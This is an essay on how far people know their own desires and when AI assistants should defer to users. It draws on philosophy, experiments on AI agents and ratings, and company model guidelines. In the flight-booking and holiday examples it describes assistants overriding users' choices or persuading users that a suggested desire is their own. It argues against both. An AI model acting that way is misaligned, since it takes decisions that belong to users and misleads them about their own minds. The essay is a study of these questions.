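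For Moran, it matters whether Martin has made up his mind. If he has, Ruth can't overrule him by citing his past, though she can argue that the job isn't worth wanting or that his desires haven't followed his judgement. But in *Elusive reasons* (2003), Lawlor draws on social psychology to argue that someone can be the author of an attitude and still lack authority when she reports it. Martin might misremember why he decided on the promotion months ago, and misdescribe what he decided. If the dispute is about whether Martin wants the promotion *more* than he wants to keep visiting sites, Baker's account applies, and Ruth would need to show that he keeps choosing the sites even after judging that he wants the promotion more.

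For Bar-On, whether Ruth can reasonably question Martin depends on how he speaks. If he blurts out "I want that job" when he hears about the vacancy, Ruth would need signs of insincerity or self-deception to doubt him. If he says it slowly, after reviewing his career, he may be reporting a conclusion about himself, and she can reasonably ask how he reached it.

None of this evidence would entitle Ruth to tell Martin's manager that he doesn't want the promotion. On Bettcher's account, twenty years together may allow her to raise her doubts with him in private, as a close friend could. She would still wrong him if she treated her own view as final, however good her evidence was.

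### Which reports have the strongest claim to belief

Statements about passing wants carry the most authority. When Jim says that he wants tea, his desire is active as he speaks, he has little reason to pretend, and nobody else is likely to know better. Rankings come next, if the person has compared the options, as the people choosing homes had. Rankings carry less authority when they concern a career or a child, because people have few comparisons to learn from and may not yet have a preference to report.

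People have less authority about their long-term ambitions. Martin's word is good evidence of what he is committed to, but someone who has lived with him for years may be able to tell as well as he can whether the job attracts him and whether he will pursue it. People have the least authority about their reasons for wanting something, at least when those reasons are meant to explain what caused the desire. Martin can probably say which advantages of the job he has thought about, but he may do no better than an outsider at guessing what else influenced him.

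The order changes when the cases are ranked by how much restraint people owe each other. Contradicting Jim about his tea is rude at most, but telling Martin that he has no real ambition could hurt him deeply and be an attempt to run his life, even if the claim is true.

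## When should an AI system follow what users say they want?

Suppose Martin tells an AI assistant, "I want to apply for head of department. Write me a covering letter." His first sentence is part of a request, which settles what the assistant is to do, but it is also a description of Martin, and Ruth may be right that it is false. Even if it is, the assistant should still write the letter. People apply for jobs they don't much want because they need the money or would like to keep their options open, and Martin is entitled to apply however he feels about the job.

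Doubting the description is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse the request. Good reasons to refuse don't depend on such doubt. If Martin asked the assistant to delete a rival's application, for example, it should refuse even if he sincerely wanted this.

A user's self-description matters more when the request depends on it. If Martin types "Find me a job I'd really want", he has left the choice to the assistant. Both what he says about himself and his six miserable months as head are then evidence of what would suit him.

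Many requests fall somewhere between these two. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a ticket with an extremely long layover, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. The traveller did want a cheap flight, but he didn't think to mention layovers. An agent that noticed the problem in time could do one of four things:

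- *Ask* whether he minds the layover.
- *Suggest* a slightly dearer flight with a short connection, and leave the choice to him.
- *Correct* him, by telling him that he doesn't really want the cheapest flight.
- *Override* him, by buying the dearer ticket anyway.

An agent that tells the traveller he is wrong about what he wants is correcting him, but it can still buy the ticket he asked for. If it buys the more expensive ticket instead, without mentioning his desires, it overrides him and takes a decision that was his to make. Asking a question or making a suggestion gives him the fact he was missing without correcting or overriding him.

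### Telling an agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang tested whether people guide an AI agent better with written instructions or with examples of their choices. First, 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for her, and decided whether it should use those instructions or her earlier choices. She had a reason to write good instructions, because an agent's choice might determine her bonus. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' choices.

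The researchers ran two agents for each person, both using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent given her earlier choices matched 74 per cent of her new ones, and the agent given her written instructions matched 71 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference. An agent given no information about her matched 65 per cent, presumably because some of the lotteries were plainly better than others. Even two earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions if they came from the less obvious questions.

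Showing worked better for 46 per cent of people, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with either. People were poor at telling which suited them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better agent, which is not reliably more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Ellis and Huang think the main problem was putting preferences into words. When they had Claude write the instructions, using the same 13 choices, the match rose to 73 per cent. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. (Instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own when GPT-5.4 also made the choices.)

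This shows that the information can be put into words, but not that people had it and couldn't express it. Someone who had no idea how she felt about risk would also write short, vague instructions. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by showing each person several descriptions, one of them based on her own choices. If she knows what she wants but can't express it, she should recognise the right one.

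Another result supports Ellis and Huang's explanation. Some people prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so under standard economic theory the preference shouldn't reverse. Each reversal of this general kind went with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the match for written instructions, but only 2.6 points for choices. A person might be quite sure about each choice and still struggle to write a sentence that covers both.

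### Which emails people want help with

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI system to draft an email for them. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager. Each participant saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and chose the email in each pair they would rather have help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

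People mostly chose to get help with emails that would take effort to answer. The strength of their preference for help had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when the researchers later asked them to rank the four factors, urgency came first on average.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule based on the survey gave urgency 40 per cent of the weight and effort 30 per cent. It was right 57.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that weighted all four factors equally (58.9 per cent). A rule based on people's choices gave effort 55 per cent of the weight and urgency none, and was right 61.3 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that designers who rely on what users say about themselves will be misled.

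The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is most important), but the survey-based rule gave urgency a clear advantage. The researchers also seem to have calculated the choice-based weights from the same 750 choices they used to test them, which would favor the choice-based rule.

Each participant knew which of two emails she wanted help with, but she may have been wrong about what led her to choose it, like the shoppers who didn't realise that position affected their choice of stockings. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20 per cent of the explanations they gave right after choosing, but 66 per cent of them mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that meeting a deadline sounds more professional than avoiding hard work. If the second explanation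 is right, some participants may have known their real reason and preferred not to give it.

An assistant that offers a draft and lets the user accept or decline it would avoid most of the problem. The user would only have to know whether she wanted help with the email in front of her, not what kinds of email she generally wants help with.

### Asking for facts and rewarding length

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset that other researchers had collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities of an AI system's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

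Chen and colleagues asked whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first used features a computer can count, such as numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and cautionary phrases for safety. By this measure, people's stated priorities had on average no detectable connection with their ratings.

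The researchers also measured each model by how other participants had perceived it. People who cared especially about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others thought were strong in it. The effect was small but clearly above zero, at about 0.85 rating points when the priority and the model's reputation each rose by one standard deviation. It largely disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

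The second result suggests that a poor measure caused much of the trouble in the first, since an answer can be full of numbers and names and still be false. The first result alone may therefore be weak evidence that people don't know what they want from an AI system. Morris and colleagues found much closer agreement between reports and choices, but their participants were reporting on the same attributes the researchers measured.

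Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, though the survey hadn't asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Someone who says she wants facts and then rates a long answer highly may therefore be right about what she wants but wrong about which answer provides it.

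People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The survey's questions about abstract qualities added no detectable information about how much weight people gave length, at least when the researchers looked at how each person ranked those qualities. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking "Was that too long?" than by asking whether the user values concision.

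Information about individual users did little to improve predictions of their ratings. A model trained on everyone's ratings predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher with 65.8 per cent accuracy. Adding information about that person raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better general model raised it by 1.11 points. Participants differed in stable ways, but half had held six conversations or fewer, too few to learn what was distinctive about each person. An assistant that has had similarly few conversations with a user has little basis for claiming to know her better than she knows herself.

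### The bowl of potato chips

Lai and colleagues recommend that AI systems learn from what users do, for instance from which suggestions they accept. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why what users do can also mislead. They describe a party guest who finds she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away.

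Their mathematical model applies this to someone scrolling through posts or videos. Part of her looks ahead. It gets a value *v* from each item for as long as she is interested, and it gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. The other part of her is impulsive. After each item, there is a probability *p* that she goes straight on to the next one, whether or not she is still interested. The more "moreish" the content is, the higher *p* will be. On average:

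> Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
>
> Benefit to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she can't stop.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose at first that she has no impulsive side, so that *p* = 0. She views 5 items and gets a benefit of 5. The company that runs the platform could now change the content in either of two ways:

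| Change | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting content (*q* rises to 0.9) | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish content (*p* rises to 5/6) | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the time she spends. If the company sees only how long she stays, it can't tell whether it has doubled her benefit or reduced it to zero. If it makes the content any more moreish, her expected benefit becomes negative and she stops visiting. This could happen even if the company cared only about her welfare.

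Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the cases apart. A company can ask users how satisfied they were, or compare how long they wanted to stay with how long they did. It can check whether fewer people are visiting even though those who come stay longer. It can also interrupt scrolling with a break, since someone who leaves at that point had probably had enough already. The first two methods rely on what people say, so companies still need users' reports as well as data on their behaviour.

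The argument assumes that what the forward-looking part of a person prefers is what she "actually" wants. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this as a perspective without trying to prove it. Sinclair wants to give up smoking and also wants a cigarette, and it would be odd to say that only one of these desires is real. His behaviour doesn't show which desire he would like others to help him with. If he has told an assistant not to order cigarettes for him, his past orders are no reason to ignore that instruction.

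The same problem limits what Ellis and Huang's experiment can show, because they scored each agent by how well it matched a person's later choices. If someone keeps choosing lotteries carelessly, an agent that copies her will score well. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what a person truly prefers when her statements and choices diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to the present.

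### When a report and a prediction disagree

Even if a system predicts what people want more accurately than they report it, it shouldn't necessarily act on its predictions. Suppose a user has two options, her reports of which she wants are right 80 per cent of the time, and an assistant's predictions are right 85 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent of each other. In 100 decisions, we would expect:

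| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Report right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Report wrong** | 17 | 3 |

The report and the prediction differ in 29 cases, and the report is right in 12 of them (about 41 per cent). If all mistakes were equally bad, the assistant should go with its prediction.

But the mistakes may not be equally bad. A user who gets what she asked for and doesn't like it can see what went wrong and ask for something else. If the assistant wrongly replaces her choice, she gets the worse option and also loses her say in the matter, and she may not find out until it is too late to change. Suppose that wrongly deferring to her costs 1 and wrongly overriding her costs 2. The average cost in each disagreement is:

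> Defer = (17/29) × 1 = 0.59
>
> Override = (12/29) × 2 = 0.83

Deferring to the user is better, even though the user's report is more likely to be wrong. Overriding it would be better only if wrongly overriding were less than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly deferring, or if the predictions were right more than about 89 per cent of the time.

Ellis and Huang's results support a similar answer. Their two agents disagreed about 25 per cent of the time, and the agent that used past choices was right about 3 percentage points more often overall. Because there were only two options, exactly one agent was right in each disagreement, so the agent that used past choices was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the agent that used instructions was right in about 11, or 44 per cent. If wrongly overriding instructions were twice as bad as wrongly following them, an agent should still follow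 them when they conflict with past choices.

The case for deferring depends on the assumption that errors are independent, though. Suppose the user and the assistant are both wrong in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 3, perhaps because a passing enthusiasm has affected both what she says and what she has recently done. They would then disagree in only 15 cases, and her report would be right in 5 of them. Deferring and overriding would have the same average loss, 0.67, so the case for deferring would no longer be clear.

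A cheap question usually beats both. Suppose that asking the user costs 0.1 in time and annoyance, and that once she sees what the disagreement is about, her answer is right 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant follows her answer:

> Ask = 0.10 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.20

This is about a third of the loss from deferring. Her answer doesn't have to be very reliable, since asking is better than deferring as long as she is right in more than about 51 per cent of these cases. But if she only repeats what she said before, the assistant has annoyed her for nothing, so the question has to give her something new to consider, such as the length of the layover.

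The assistant shouldn't ask every time. When the report and the prediction agree, both are wrong in only 3 of 71 cases, so even a perfect answer would improve the result by about 0.04 on average, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking.

### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave, though OpenAI admits that they don't yet fully do so. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If an instruction seems to conflict with the user's goal, or the user may have made a mistake, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences. For example, if a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, it can offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back.

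OpenAI allows its models to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but says they should respect her final decision. They must also keep to the tasks she has agreed to, even if doing something else seems better for her. If she is having trouble with a colleague, a model may advise her on what to say but must not message the colleague itself. OpenAI's models may ask and suggest, but they may not override a user just because they think they know better what she wants.

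An AI system may refuse a request without doubting that the user wants what she asks for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has set up a model as a maths tutor and told it not to give away answers. A student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem for him. The model should keep giving hints because the company's instructions outrank the student's, whether or not he really wants to learn algebra.

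OpenAI also recognises that asking questions has drawbacks. If a model asks for confirmation too often, users may get into the habit of approving everything, and their answers will no longer show what they want. Models should therefore assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't train models to decide for themselves which instructions they should follow. If models decided according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a great many people. This argument is about whose values should prevail, not how well people know their own minds, so it would still apply if models became very good at predicting what users want.

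Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but needn't fix them. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

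These rules work best when a user has given an instruction and the model can ask about it. They help less when a model has to weigh a general statement against a record of behaviour. Ellis and Huang gave an agent a person's instructions and her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 per cent. This doesn't necessarily break any rule, because both were evidence of what she would pick. But a user who thinks her written instructions settle the matter might be surprised by how often the agent follows her past choices instead.

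### Suggestions that create the desire

Suppose Katherine tells an assistant about her daydreams and her pang of envy, and it replies, "It's clear that you want another child." She agrees, feels relieved, and starts to make plans. But judging that you want something can help create the desire, so her agreement is poor evidence that she already wanted another child when the assistant replied.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference when someone asks them for it. If so, the way an assistant asks can affect what they end up wanting. None of the three experiments on AI systems tests this, but a company could easily mistake such influence for accuracy. Suppose 100 people are undecided between two holidays, and without any suggestion half would choose the coast and half the mountains. An assistant tosses a coin for each person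 and announces, "You want the coast" or "You want the mountains." If 70 of them agree, the assistant seems to be right 70 per cent of the time. If the assistant had not announced the results, the coin would have matched only about 50 of their choices.

A company that trained its models on such agreement would reward them for being persuasive. To measure how well a model predicts what people want, researchers have to record its predictions without showing them to users, then see what the users say or choose. The 85 per cent in the calculation above would justify nothing if it came from people who had already heard the prediction.

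An assistant can make suggestions without deceiving anyone, just as a friend who mentions a new restaurant may give someone a desire to go there. But if the assistant presents a desire it has suggested as one it discovered in the user, the user has less reason to ask whether the idea appeals to them. They may also find it harder to disagree with a claim about their own mind if they think the assistant has studied everything they have ever typed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda, and should work to understand their goals and clarify assumptions. An assistant with no agenda could still mislead a user by being too sure of what they want.

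The AI system could reduce the risk by letting her speak first. If it asks what she imagines when she thinks about a second child, her answer at least won't echo the system's own opinion. It can then point out something she said, such as that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and ask what she makes of it. Lai and colleagues similarly propose showing email users a record of which messages they have asked for help with. Users can check this evidence against their own memory and decide for themselves what it shows about them.
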